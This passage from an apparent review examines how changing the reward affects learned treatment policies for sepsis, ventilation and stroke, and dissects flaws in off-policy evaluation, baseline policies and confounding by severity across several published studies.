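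The size of the error may not carry over to sepsis. Frost and colleagues concede that their simulated patients were simpler than real ones and that the time between decisions was random, whereas a doctor returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Still, of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 put their data into regular time steps and 45 judged their policies only on old records.

Shorter time steps may help. Sun found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that steps of one or two hours, instead of the usual four, gave the best overall performance and stability, although that comparison also relied on old records. A frozen policy can't switch to shorter steps without becoming a different policy. But its reward can use the original timestamps, so a team could compare the last lactate reading before each dose with the first one after it.

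### Scoring policies that should lose

An easy way to test the whole evaluation procedure is to score policies that nobody would want. Luo and colleagues included policies that gave random doses, no drugs, maximum doses or an alternating pattern. Under a reward based on NEWS2 and death, the doctors' patients had an average return of −4.39, where higher is better. The WIS estimate for the random policy was −3.84, so random dosing appeared to be better than the doctors' treatment.

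The doubly robust estimates were stranger, scoring the no-drug policy at −1.55 and the maximum-dose policy at −0.19, both far ahead of the doctors. Only one of the ten policies compared beat maximum doses. These estimates don't show that every patient with sepsis needs the largest dose of every drug, and they can't support a claim that a learned policy beats doctors either. Part of the gap may come from comparing a doubly robust estimate with a plain average, so a team should also run the clinicians' policy through the same estimator. If the result is far from the doctors' actual average, the error is in the model.

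Oddly, the no-drug policy, the alternating policy and one of the learned policies also all scored exactly −4.58 under WIS. That would happen if the same few patients received nearly all the weight in all three estimates.

Gottesman and colleagues found that one of their weighted estimators ranked never treating anyone above all the other policies, because it gave weight only to patients whose doctors had seen no need for fluid or vasopressors. They also examined a popular graph that plots mortality against the difference between the actual and the recommended dose. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, as Komorowski and colleagues had found for the AI Clinician. But they got much the same curve for random doses and for no treatment, because confounding by severity of illness is enough to produce it.

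Such baselines are becoming more common. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), for example, compares a learned sepsis policy with random, high-dose and low-dose policies. In a re-specification test, the team has to choose baselines separately for each reward. If the reward penalizes heavy treatment, the no-drug policy may deserve its high score, so a maximum-dose policy is a better check.

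### Choosing rewards that the records can evaluate

Old records can evaluate some policies much better than others. Since the reward determines which policy training produces, Prasad and colleagues looked for rewards that lead to policies the records can evaluate with confidence. They call a reward admissible if it passes two tests. Let μ be the totals for the best policy under that reward, μ<sub>c</sub> the totals for the doctors, and μ<sub>lb</sub> a pessimistic version of μ that allows for statistical uncertainty. The conditions are

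$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c}\le\frac{w\cdot\mu_c}{w\cdot\mu}\le\Delta_c\qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot\mu_{lb}\ge(1-\Delta_e)\,w\cdot\mu$$

The first test requires the new policy's score to be within a factor Δ<sub>c</sub> of the doctors' score. The second requires the lower confidence limit to be close to the estimate. In the earlier example with a lactate weight of 0.5, the doctors scored 6.8 and policy B, which was trained for that reward, scored 7.9. Prasad and colleagues used Δ<sub>c</sub> = 1.8 and Δ<sub>e</sub> = 0.4 for their hospital data. With those values, the ratio of the doctors' score to policy B's, 0.86, easily passes the first test. The second test requires a lower limit of at least 4.7, which is well below the doctors' 6.8. An admissible reward can therefore still leave doubt about whether the new policy is better than current practice.

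One test of the method used data from 6,883 admissions to study taking patients off mechanical ventilators. The reward combined penalties for long ventilation, for having to put the breathing tube back, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. If a designer proposes weights that fail, the method searches for the nearest ones that pass. Starting from a penalty for long ventilation alone, the search gave that penalty a weight of 0.72 and the other two 0.14 each, which raised the effective sample size from 8 to 14. Starting from a penalty for replacing the tube alone, the effective sample size rose from 304 to 352. The search increased the effective sample size every time, but the choice of starting reward had a far larger effect.

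A drawback of the first test is that it ties the reward to what doctors already do, and Prasad and colleagues note that doctors tend to keep patients on ventilators too long. The test also needs positive scores, so in a toy example Prasad and colleagues added a constant to make them positive. This changes the result. In the sepsis example, adding 10 points to both scores would raise the ratio from 0.86 to 0.94 without any change in treatment.

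In a re-specification test the policy stays frozen, so a better reward can't raise its effective sample size. Prasad and colleagues achieved their gains by training a new policy for each reward. The second test is still useful because the confidence limit depends on how much returns vary among the patients who carry weight in the estimate, which differs between rewards. A team could calculate this limit for the frozen policy under each reward in its panel and state in advance how wide an interval is too wide to interpret. Rewards that fail should stay in the published results, marked as undecided, because dropping them could remove the rewards under which the policy departs furthest from what doctors do.

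## What happened when sepsis policies were given different rewards?

To find out how much the reward matters in sepsis, researchers have mostly retrained policies with new rewards rather than rescored existing ones. Five studies from 2020 to 2026 retrained policies this way, four of them before 2025. The new rewards often changed the doses, sometimes dramatically. It is much less clear whether these changes would help patients, because the estimates of benefit have serious problems.

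### How much the doses changed

In 2020, Lu, Shahn and colleagues, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, compared a short-term reward with several long-term ones. They used the records of 7,956 patients, divided into one-hour steps. Their short-term reward came every hour and equalled the fall in the patient's predicted log odds of dying within 30 days. The long-term reward depended on the patient's last SOFA score *Y* and on the number of hours *H* that the patient lived after admission:

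$$U=\begin{cases}\log\left(1+\dfrac{24-Y}{C}\right) & \text{if the patient lived at least a year}\\[2ex] \log\left(1+\dfrac{H}{8760}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant *C* sets how much the last SOFA score matters among survivors. The smaller it is, the more points a low score earns.

The long-term rewards led to more aggressive treatment. At every value of *C* the team tried, the policy gave high fluid doses more often than it did under the short-term reward. With *C* at 100, it chose the highest fluid dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the short-term policy and 10% for the doctors.

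However, the reward with *C* at 100 looks badly designed. A patient who lives for a year and has a perfect last SOFA score of 0 earns log 1.24, or 0.22. A patient who dies after six months earns log 1.5, or 0.41. Unless the printed formula contains a mistake, dying at six months earns more than surviving the year with any SOFA score. Lu and colleagues intended large values of *C* to make the reward depend only on survival time.

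The comparison also changed more than the reward. The team used the same patients, variables and type of network throughout, but in this experiment they stopped training after 15,000 steps instead of the usual 100,000. They trained each policy five times and kept the best run, which they chose by a doubly robust estimate for the short-term reward. That wasn't feasible for the long-term rewards, so they used the network's own value estimates instead. Choosing the highest of five such estimates favours the run that overestimates most, which may explain some of the extra fluid.

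The long-term policies were also less stable. Across the five runs, how often they chose each of the 25 doses varied much more than under the short-term reward. Even the short-term policies used vasopressors differently from run to run, although their estimated values were similar. A team that looked only at estimated value would have had no reason to prefer one of them.

Other design choices had effects just as large. When Lu and colleagues replaced the network that summarises a patient's history with a very similar type, the share of hours in which the policy recommended a vasopressor rose from 60% to 77%. Doctors gave one in 16% of hours. When the team left past treatment out of the patient's state, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step, which they considered obviously harmful. Researchers who retrain a policy with a different reward can easily mistake effects like these for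 the effect of the reward.

How much the doses change also depends on the training method. Luo and colleagues compared several methods under three rewards: survival to hospital discharge, Raghu and colleagues' formula with SOFA and lactate, and NEWS2 with a penalty for death. The learned policies' doses differ between rewards, which implies that the team retrained the policies for each one. The table shows how closely the policies' doses match doctors' doses, using an F1 score where 1 is perfect agreement.

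| Training method | Survival | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Imitation of doctors | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Imitation is a useful control because it learns to copy doctors without using the reward. Its agreement with them still varied by 0.03, so differences of that size are probably noise. The deep Q-network's agreement fell much further, from 0.20 to 0.06. Conservative Q-learning, which gives low values to doses that doctors seldom chose, instead came closer to the doctors under NEWS2. Implicit Q-learning hardly changed, and its average error in the fluid dose was identical to a hundredth of a millilitre under survival and under SOFA with lactate. A team that used only implicit Q-learning might therefore conclude that the reward doesn't matter,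 even though the deep Q-network's results suggest that it does.

### Penalties for four dangerous doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran a more targeted experiment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous treatment decisions, and counted how often doctors and the original AI Clinician made each one. They then added a penalty for all four to the reward and retrained the system.

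| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Doctors chose the hazardous dose | Original AI Clinician compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% | Less often |
| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% | Less often |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% | No significant difference |
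| The highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of surplus fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% | Less often |

The retrained policy chose the hazardous dose less often than the original in three of the four situations and did not differ significantly in the fourth. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices in 984,269 recorded steps. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929.

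The large penalty had a small effect. The retrained policy still made 94% as many hazardous choices as the original. Festor and colleagues chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error because it was enough to change the policy. If survival and death still scored +100 and −100, one hazardous dose lowered the expected reward as much as a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of dying.

This may be because the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and assigns each group a single dose. If the retrained version kept those groups, it could not change the dose for one patient with low blood pressure without changing it for everyone else in the group. When only a few patients in a group meet the definition of a hazard, the group's average penalty is small.

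Komorowski and colleagues produced the original 2018 policy by policy iteration, but Festor and colleagues retrained with Q-learning, which updates its value estimates from one recorded step at a time. If Festor and colleagues compared their new policy with the original, some of the change may come from the training method rather than the penalty.

Not every choice on the list is a mistake. When doctors left low blood pressure untreated, the patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and low lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated it because these patients were otherwise fairly well. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. The hazard counts therefore show that the penalty changed the policy in the intended direction, but not that the new doses are safer for each patient.

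### Would patients do better?

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's value. The median estimate was 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. They describe the retrained policy's value as only slightly lower than the original's.

These numbers are hard to believe. On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 means that at least 99.7% of patients survive, and a value of 0 means that half of them die. The penalties would lower the doctors' score, but far too little to explain it, because doctors made a hazardous choice in about 2% of steps and the penalties average less than one point per step. In Luo and colleagues' data, which come from the same hospital database, the doctors' patients averaged 61.5 on the same scale.

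Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, went further and converted values into death rates. They used records of 14,012 patients and built seven rewards from three pairs of measurements: SOFA and a shorter bedside version of it, blood pressure and lactate, and blood oxygen and clotting time. They used a decision-tree method to pick the last pair as the measurements most closely related to death.

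| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and short SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, short SOFA, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, short SOFA, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors' treatment | 14.5% |

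Yu and Huang trained a new policy for each reward with the same algorithm. As they did so, they used inverse reinforcement learning to keep adjusting the weights within each reward to fit what doctors did. They conclude that blood oxygen and clotting time can play an important role, and that a reward should combine such measurements with those in the guidelines.

Oddly, though, the reward based on blood pressure and lactate gave the worst policy, and the one based on blood oxygen and clotting time gave a policy no better than the doctors. The reward that used all four measurements gave the best policy. The measurements may complement each other, but an unstable training method could also produce this pattern, and Yu and Huang give only one result per reward.

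A more basic problem is that these death rates are estimates. Yu and Huang grouped recorded steps by their estimated value, calculated the mortality of the patients in each group, and drew a curve relating value to mortality. They then estimated each policy's value and read its mortality off the curve. But they don't state which reward they used to estimate those values. If each policy's value came from its own reward, the seven values are in different units. Doubling a reward would double the best policy's value from 0.23 to 0.46, and the curve would then give a lower death rate for the same doses.

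Even with a common reward, the curve describes differences between patients. Healthier patients have higher values and die less often, so a treatment that raises the estimated value won't necessarily reduce deaths by the amount on the curve.

Reports of the doctors' doses also differ widely. According to Yu and Huang, doctors most often gave high doses of both fluid and vasopressor, and the learned policies gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor. Lu and colleagues, using the same database, found that doctors gave no vasopressor in 84% of hours. The two teams selected patients and defined dose levels differently, but a gap this large needs an explanation before anyone relies on the claim that the policies use less of both drugs.

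### A reward learned from discharge summaries

The newest of the five studies has the cleanest design, because Tan and colleagues changed only the reward between policies and judged every policy by the same outcomes. They reasoned that a doctor's written summary of a hospital stay contains a judgement about how well the stay went, including matters that survival alone leaves out.

A language model scored the summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays from 1 (a sudden and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). Three clinicians checked 150 of the summaries. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time.

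Tan and colleagues then trained a network to give points at each four-hour step, so that stays with better summaries earned higher totals. If two stays have totals *R*<sub>i</sub> and *R*<sub>j</sub>, the modelled probability that the first is better is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training gave more weight to pairs whose scores were far apart and to summaries that described the sepsis treatment in detail.

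They trained one policy on this reward and others on survival, SOFA with lactate, and NEWS2. They then measured how far each policy's doses were from the doctors' doses, and tested whether patients did worse when the difference was larger. The outcomes were hospital death, days in the first week without vasopressors, ventilation or dialysis, and hours until shock resolved. The table shows the change in each outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and initial severity.

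| Policy trained on | Odds of death in hospital | Days without organ support | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| SOFA and lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

This method rates a policy well if patients did worse when their doctors departed from it. The discharge-summary policy did about as well as the survival policy on deaths and had the strongest results on recovery. Tan and colleagues take the recovery result as evidence that summaries capture aspects of recovery that other rewards miss.

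The random policy's results cast doubt on that reading. Random doses shouldn't be related to recovery at all, but patients whose doctors disagreed more with those doses recovered from shock 4.2 hours sooner. This association was highly significant and almost as large as the one for the survival policy, though Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent.

The likely cause is that disagreement with random doses is partly a sign that the doctor gave no drugs, which happens more often when patients are doing well. Each drug has five dose levels, from 0 to 4. A random dose is on average 2 levels away from no dose, but only 1.2 levels away from the middle dose.

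The same problem could favour the discharge-summary policy. This policy recommends minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so large disagreement with it often means that a doctor gave a lot of drugs, probably because the patient was getting worse. Adjusting for severity at the start doesn't remove this bias. Two of the outcomes also depend directly on vasopressors, because days on vasopressors don't count as days without organ support, and shock doesn't count as resolved until vasopressors stop. A doctor who gives a vasopressor when the policy recommends none therefore increases the disagreement and worsens both outcomes by definition. Testing a policy that never gives drugs would show how much of the result comes from these effects.

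Tan and colleagues also repeated the study on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They used a version of the reward without retraining it, but trained new policies on the Amsterdam data. The discharge-summary policy still had the largest association with days without organ support, at −0.59 compared with −0.52 for the survival policy, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The reward therefore transferred fairly well to another country, although the researchers compared the policies using the same method as before.

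### The same fixed rules under three rewards

Luo and colleagues rescored some policies under different rewards, but only very simple ones. They compared ten policies under their three rewards, using nine measures, 13 sets of patients and five random starting points, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Some of the ten were fixed rules, such as always giving the maximum dose, so only their scores could change with the reward.

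The table shows the weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates for the whole test set. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Survival (±100) | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (actual average) | 61.5 | 9.5 | −4.39 |
| Random, at the frequencies in the records | 86.9 | 16.4 | −3.78 |
| No drugs | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.58 |
| Maximum doses | −89.1 | −12.3 | −4.62 |
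| Imitation of doctors | 86.7 | 15.5 | −4.22 |
| Deep Q-network | 87.6 | 12.4 | −3.79 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.4 | 13.8 | −4.10 |

Under NEWS2, the deep Q-network was the best learned policy, but it only matched a rule that ignores the patient and picks doses at random, with the same frequencies as in the records. The deep Q-network also scored well on survival, but fell below the no-drug rule on SOFA and lactate. Luo and colleagues also counted wins across all nine measures, and the winner changed with the reward. Conservative Q-learning won most often under the survival reward, and the deep Q-network won most often under NEWS2. Under SOFA and lactate, imitation won more often than any learned policy.

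However, those rankings are weak evidence. A policy that imitates doctors should score about as well as they do, but this one's survival score was 25 points higher than the doctors', equivalent to roughly 13 percentage points of survival.

The no-drug rule's score suggests why. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient who survives a full 72-hour record of 18 steps earns 100 × 0.99<sup>17</sup>, or 84.29, which matches that score to two decimal places. Nearly all the weight must therefore be on survivors with full-length records, perhaps on a single patient. The random rule's score of 86.87 likewise matches the return of a patient who survives a 15-step record. Changing the reward rescored these few patients and revealed little about the treatment rules.

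The results for the maximum-dose rule show that the NEWS2 reward is also flawed, since a policy could do well under it by letting patients die early. The rule's survival score of −89.1 means that most of the weight fell on patients who died. Yet under NEWS2 it scored almost the same as the no-drug rule, whose weight fell on survivors. The reward deducts NEWS2 divided by 20 at every step and only 1 point for death. Before discounting, a patient with a NEWS2 of 10 who dies after four steps loses 3 points, while a patient with a NEWS2 of 6 who survives after 18 steps loses 5.4.

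The doubly robust estimates had a different fault. They ranked maximum doses second under all three rewards, each time just behind the deep Q-network. This consistency seems to come from a broken estimate, so it is less reassuring than it would normally be. On survival, all ten policies scored between −0.95 and −0.35, while the doctors' patients averaged 61.5. Luo and colleagues found that the errors of the underlying value model clustered around 100 points, as would happen if the model predicted about 0 for everyone, whether they lived or died.

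### The experiment that is missing

None of these five studies froze a learned sepsis policy and estimated its full value under a new reward. Festor and colleagues did part of this when they counted the original AI Clinician's hazardous choices, which its training reward did not penalize. The count needs no off-policy evaluation, because a hazard depends only on the patient's present state and the recommended dose. But it covers only the situations that arose under the doctors' treatment, so it would not change if the policy prevented low blood pressure or caused more of it.

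Tan and colleagues did not use off-policy evaluation, on the grounds that values under different rewards can't be compared. That is true if each policy is scored only under its own reward, but the policies can be compared if all of them are scored under every reward. The medR study did roughly this when it scored all its sepsis policies under one separate reward, though nobody has validated that reward.

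A complete version of the safety experiment would need four scores. The example below uses invented numbers, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a penalty of 30 for each hazardous dose, and no discounting.

| Policy | Survival only | Survival with safety penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on survival | 60 | 50 |
| Retrained with penalties | 58 | 54 |

The original policy scores 60 under the original reward, and the retrained policy scores 54 under the new one. This difference combines lost survival with penalties, which the full table separates. Retraining lowers the survival score by 2 points, which means one extra death per 100 patients. It also reduces penalties from 10 points to 4, which means 20 fewer hazardous doses per 100 patients. Under the new reward, the original policy's regret is 4 points.

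Clinicians would have good reason to question that result, because doctors believe the listed hazards lead to organ failure and death. If avoiding them appears to increase deaths, either the hazard definitions include some sensible doses or the survival estimate is wrong. To find out which, the team would need to review the patients for whom the two policies recommend different treatments.

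## Can a changed reward make a policy look better than it is?

A changed reward can raise a policy's estimated lead over doctors without improving patient outcomes. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee describes an example from stroke treatment. Under a standard reward, a learned policy seemed to do slightly better than doctors. Adding a penalty for early deterioration made the lead larger and statistically much more convincing, but most of the lead disappeared once Rhee adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start.

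### The treatments and the rewards

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors prescribe antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, or anticoagulants, to prevent another stroke, often with a statin to lower cholesterol. Rhee used the records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from April 2018. The policy chose treatment twice, in the acute phase and at discharge, each time from six combinations of these drugs, including none.

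Rhee first tried five families of algorithms on a common reward, and none showed an improvement over doctors. Rhee used only one of the five, conservative Q-learning, in the main comparison of rewards, and tried 14 reward designs in all.

The outcome was disability three months after the stroke, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward at the end was

$$r=-\frac{\text{disability}}{6}-0.3\,\mathbb{1}(\text{death})+0.1\,\mathbb{1}(\text{disability}\le 1)$$

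A patient with no symptoms earned 0.1, one with a disability score of 3 earned −0.5, and one who died earned −1.3. There was also an earlier reward for improvement in the first 24 hours, but about 80% of records lacked the necessary reading, and Rhee counted those as 0. The second reward deducted a further 0.2 if the patient's stroke became clearly more severe within 72 hours.

Disability at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at the start. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features, leaving out the treatments, and rewarded the policy for doing better than predicted:

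$$r=-\frac{\text{disability}-\text{predicted disability}}{6}$$

Under this reward, a patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3 adds 0.17, while one predicted to score 1 who ends at 2 subtracts 0.17, despite being less disabled than the first. Rhee adjusted the deterioration penalty the same way, by subtracting each patient's predicted risk of deteriorating.

Stroke trials already use similar adjustments. *The effect of covariate adjustment for baseline severity in acute stroke* (Garofolo, Yeatts and colleagues, 2013) discusses trials that define success differently for patients with different prognoses. *Correction*, an amendment to the plan for a trial of paracetamol in stroke, gives an example in which an outcome is good if it is better than the patient's prognosis suggested. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the adjustment mainly makes the comparison more precise.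 With old records, it also has to correct for doctors having chosen the treatment.

### How prognosis can pass for a benefit

Suppose two drugs work equally well. Patients with mild strokes end with a disability score of 1 and patients with severe strokes end with 4, whichever drug they get. Doctors tend to give drug A to the mild cases.

| Drug | Mild strokes | Severe strokes | Average disability |
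|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 patients | 10 patients | 1.6 |
| B | 10 patients | 40 patients | 3.4 |

The average across all 100 patients is 2.5. If the evaluation model doesn't distinguish mild strokes from severe ones, it will predict an average of 1.6 for a policy that gives everyone drug A. The policy would then seem to beat the doctors by 0.9 points of disability, or 0.15 points of reward, even though the true difference is zero.

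Adding a penalty for early deterioration increases the policy's false lead. If 5% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases deteriorate early, the rate is 8% among patients on drug A and 12.5% overall, so a penalty of 0.2 raises the lead from 0.15 to 0.159. Subtracting each patient's predicted disability and predicted risk of deterioration removes the whole lead, because every group did exactly as well as predicted.

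The false advantage appears only if the model doesn't account for severity. If mild cases were compared only with mild cases, and severe cases only with severe ones, there would be no difference between the drugs, even with the raw reward.

The Korean data have a similar pattern. Doctors prescribed statins to 92.0% of men under 65, whose average stroke severity was 3.3, and to 87.5% of women aged 75 or over, whose average was 5.3. Patients on statins would therefore tend to do better even if statins did nothing.

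### What happened to the estimated gain

Rhee estimated each policy's lead over doctors with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which learns to predict a fixed policy's total reward.

| Outcome in the reward | No deterioration penalty | Raw penalty | Penalty minus predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual disability | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | Not reported |
| Disability minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

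One level of disability equals 0.167 points, so the standard reward's gain of +0.0069 (p = 0.048) is equivalent to about 4 in 100 patients ending one level better. The gain is equivalent to about 6 in 100 with the raw penalty (p = 0.0002) and 1.5 in 100 with both parts adjusted (p = 0.291), which chance could easily produce. The standard reward's result is also weak, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the 14 rewards tried.

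Rhee describes the main experiment as a 2 by 2 design, which would combine a raw or adjusted outcome with a raw or adjusted penalty to separate the effects of the two adjustments. But the result for a raw outcome with an adjusted penalty is missing. The reported effects instead match the first two columns of the table, which compare no penalty with a raw one. Adjusting the outcome lowers the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it, over four times as much.

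Rhee's 218.6% figure comes from a two-step adjustment that reduces the policy's estimated gain over doctors from +0.0101 to +0.0025. Adjusting the outcome lowers the gain by 0.0167, and then adjusting the penalty raises it by 0.0090. The net fall is 0.0076, and the first step is 218.6% of that. The percentage is above 100 because the first step lowered the gain by more than the net fall, not because 218.6% of a benefit was false. After that step, the policy looked worse than doctors, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, which would be strange if the adjustment only removed a false gain.

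Rhee then repeated the comparison with disability at one year, for 35,744 patients. The gain was +0.0133 with the raw outcome (p = 0.001) and −0.0004 after adjustment (p = 0.843). These patients come from the same registry, so this is not independent confirmation, but it isolates the effect of the adjustment better. At three months, the adjusted reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery, which may account for some of the change. At one year, both rewards use disability alone and differ only in whether Rhee subtracted the average or each patient's prediction.

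### Why the true gain should not have moved

Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, proved a result that changes how to read these numbers. They considered a single treatment decision and subtracted from each patient's outcome some function *f* of what doctors knew beforehand. This changes the value of every treatment rule by the same amount, much as potential-based shaping does, and the argument extends to two decisions. A policy's true lead over the clinicians' policy is therefore the same with or without the subtraction:

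$$V^{R-f}(\pi)-V^{R-f}(\pi_c)=V^{R}(\pi)-V^{R}(\pi_c)$$

If the one-year estimates of +0.0133 and −0.0004 are for the same policy, at least one is wrong. If they are for different policies, the difference between them reflects changes in both treatment and scoring.

The policies were different, at least in the three-month experiment. Rhee reports an effective sample size of 0.21% of patients for the policy trained on the standard reward and 2.5% for the one trained on the adjusted outcome. A single frozen policy would have had the same effective sample size under both rewards. The study instead retrained the policy for each reward and scored each version under the reward it was trained on.

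Estimation error probably also played a large part. In a separate analysis without a learned policy, Rhee trained one model on patients who got a statin and another on those who didn't, then compared their predictions for every patient. With raw outcomes, statins seemed to lower disability by 0.21 of a level. After Rhee subtracted predicted disability from the outcomes, the estimated benefit was 0.05. Both models had nearly all the features used to make that prediction, so accurate models would have given the same estimate both times. Only 4,403 of the 44,974 patients in this analysis had no statin, so one model had little training data.

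The problem Rhee calls "reward-embedded confounding" comes from both the reward and the model. A raw outcome depends heavily on prognosis, and an imperfect model attributes some of that effect to the treatment. Rhee could have separated this error from the effect of retraining by freezing the policy trained on the raw one-year outcome and scoring it under both one-year rewards. Rhee would have known in advance that the policy's lead should be the same under both.

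The E-value, a popular safeguard, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the reward with the raw penalty it was 18.37, which normally indicates a very robust finding. Rhee points out that the E-value covers only unrecorded factors, whereas stroke severity was recorded. The calculation is also doubtful because Rhee derived the E-value from the gain divided by its standard error, so even a tiny effect gets a huge E-value if the estimate is precise enough. Treating all 15 repeated runs as independent would have raised it to 302.

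### What the null result leaves open

Subtracting predicted prognosis can remove some real benefit. Doctors' choices depend on the patient, so a model that predicts disability from the patient's features indirectly captures part of the drugs' effect. By Zhou and colleagues' result, this would not affect a perfect evaluation, but it can affect an imperfect one. Rhee tested this by adding a known statin effect to artificial outcomes, and the adjustment removed about a quarter of that effect. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the three-month gain without the penalty from +0.0033 to about +0.0045.

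The loss may be larger if the prediction model used information from after treatment began. Rhee lists disability at discharge among the features removed from the policy's state to avoid leaking later information, but lists only the treatments as removed from the prediction model. If discharge scores stayed in that model, the adjustment would have subtracted any benefit that had appeared by discharge. The test with artificial outcomes would not have detected this, because the added effect changed only the final outcome.

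The study also had a limited chance of finding a benefit. Its specialist hospitals followed guidelines closely. The drugs mainly prevent further strokes, while disability at three months mostly reflects the original stroke. About 4,900 patients had no three-month score, and their strokes were more severe than average.

Rhee calls the remaining gain clinically small because it is a few per cent of one level of disability, and one level is supposedly the smallest difference that matters. Mishra, Sudheer and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials*, found no study that had properly measured that threshold, only a survey of neurologists' opinions. The threshold also describes a change in one patient rather than an average across patients. Few doctors would dismiss a treatment that moved 1 patient in 10 down a level, even though it would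 change the average by only 0.1.

A non-significant result does not rule out a benefit. *The Challenge of Designing Stroke Trials That Change Practice* (Goyal, McDonough and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which the share of patients who recover well rises by 6 percentage points. Experts had agreed that a 5-point gain would be worthwhile, but the trial is too small for the result to be significant. In Rhee's fully adjusted analysis, the confidence interval runs from −0.0024 to +0.0075. The upper end is equivalent to 4 or 5 patients in 100 ending one level better.

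### The same trap with lactate

*Can Coagulation System Disorders and Cytokine and Inflammatory Marker Levels Predict* notes that lactate soon after admission reflects prognosis, much as stroke severity does, while later changes can show a response to treatment. A penalty on the lactate level mixes prognosis with treatment response.

Doctors also give more vasopressors to sicker patients. If the evaluation model doesn't fully account for severity, a policy that gives fewer vasopressors will seem to prevent both deaths and high lactate. Adding the penalty could then increase the policy's lead, as it did for the stroke policy, and researchers might take this as confirmation that the policy is good.

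Sepsis may be harder than stroke in this respect, because it involves up to 18 decisions instead of two. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied a standard check for confounding to the usual sepsis set-up. The check weights patients by how likely their treatment was, then tests whether groups treated differently are similar. The paper concluded that either sepsis studies run a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for such long sequences.

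A team running a re-specification test could adapt Rhee's adjustment by predicting each patient's total lactate penalty from information available on arrival, then adding that predicted penalty back to the patient's score once. Suppose the penalty is one point for every step with lactate above 4.0 mmol/L. A patient who arrives very ill, with a predicted penalty of 6, and has 4 such steps ends up 2 points ahead. A patient with a predicted penalty of 0.5 who has one such step ends up half a point behind, despite a lower raw penalty. Adding back a prediction at every step would favour longer stays.

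The team would then score the frozen policy with and without the subtraction. The policy's true advantage over doctors is the same either way, so if the two estimates of it differ by more than random error, the evaluation is not adjusting for severity correctly and the lactate score is unreliable. Matching estimates would be weaker evidence that the score is reliable, because neither version can adjust for severity that nobody recorded.

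## Can a policy adapt to a new reward without being retrained?

An ordinary treatment policy chooses doses from the patient's state alone, so researchers who want the doses to change with the reward have to design the system to do that. Several medical teams have done so. The results are clearest in schizophrenia and breast screening, and the evidence is much weaker in intensive care.

### Three designs

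In the simplest design, the policy takes the reward weights as input, alongside the patient's state. The weights vary during training, so the policy can learn which doses suit which priorities.

A system can also keep a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to plan again when the reward changes. The AI Clinician's table of transition probabilities is one such model. One could rerun policy iteration on it with a new reward, without any new records. This comes close to retraining, since it produces a new policy, but the model of the patients stays fixed.

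The remaining design stores separate predictions for each possible dose, such as the chance of survival and the number of later steps with high lactate. A new reward changes only how much each prediction counts.

None of these designs guarantees that the doses will respond, as Shah and colleagues' experiment with coloured spheres showed.

### A test from animal psychology

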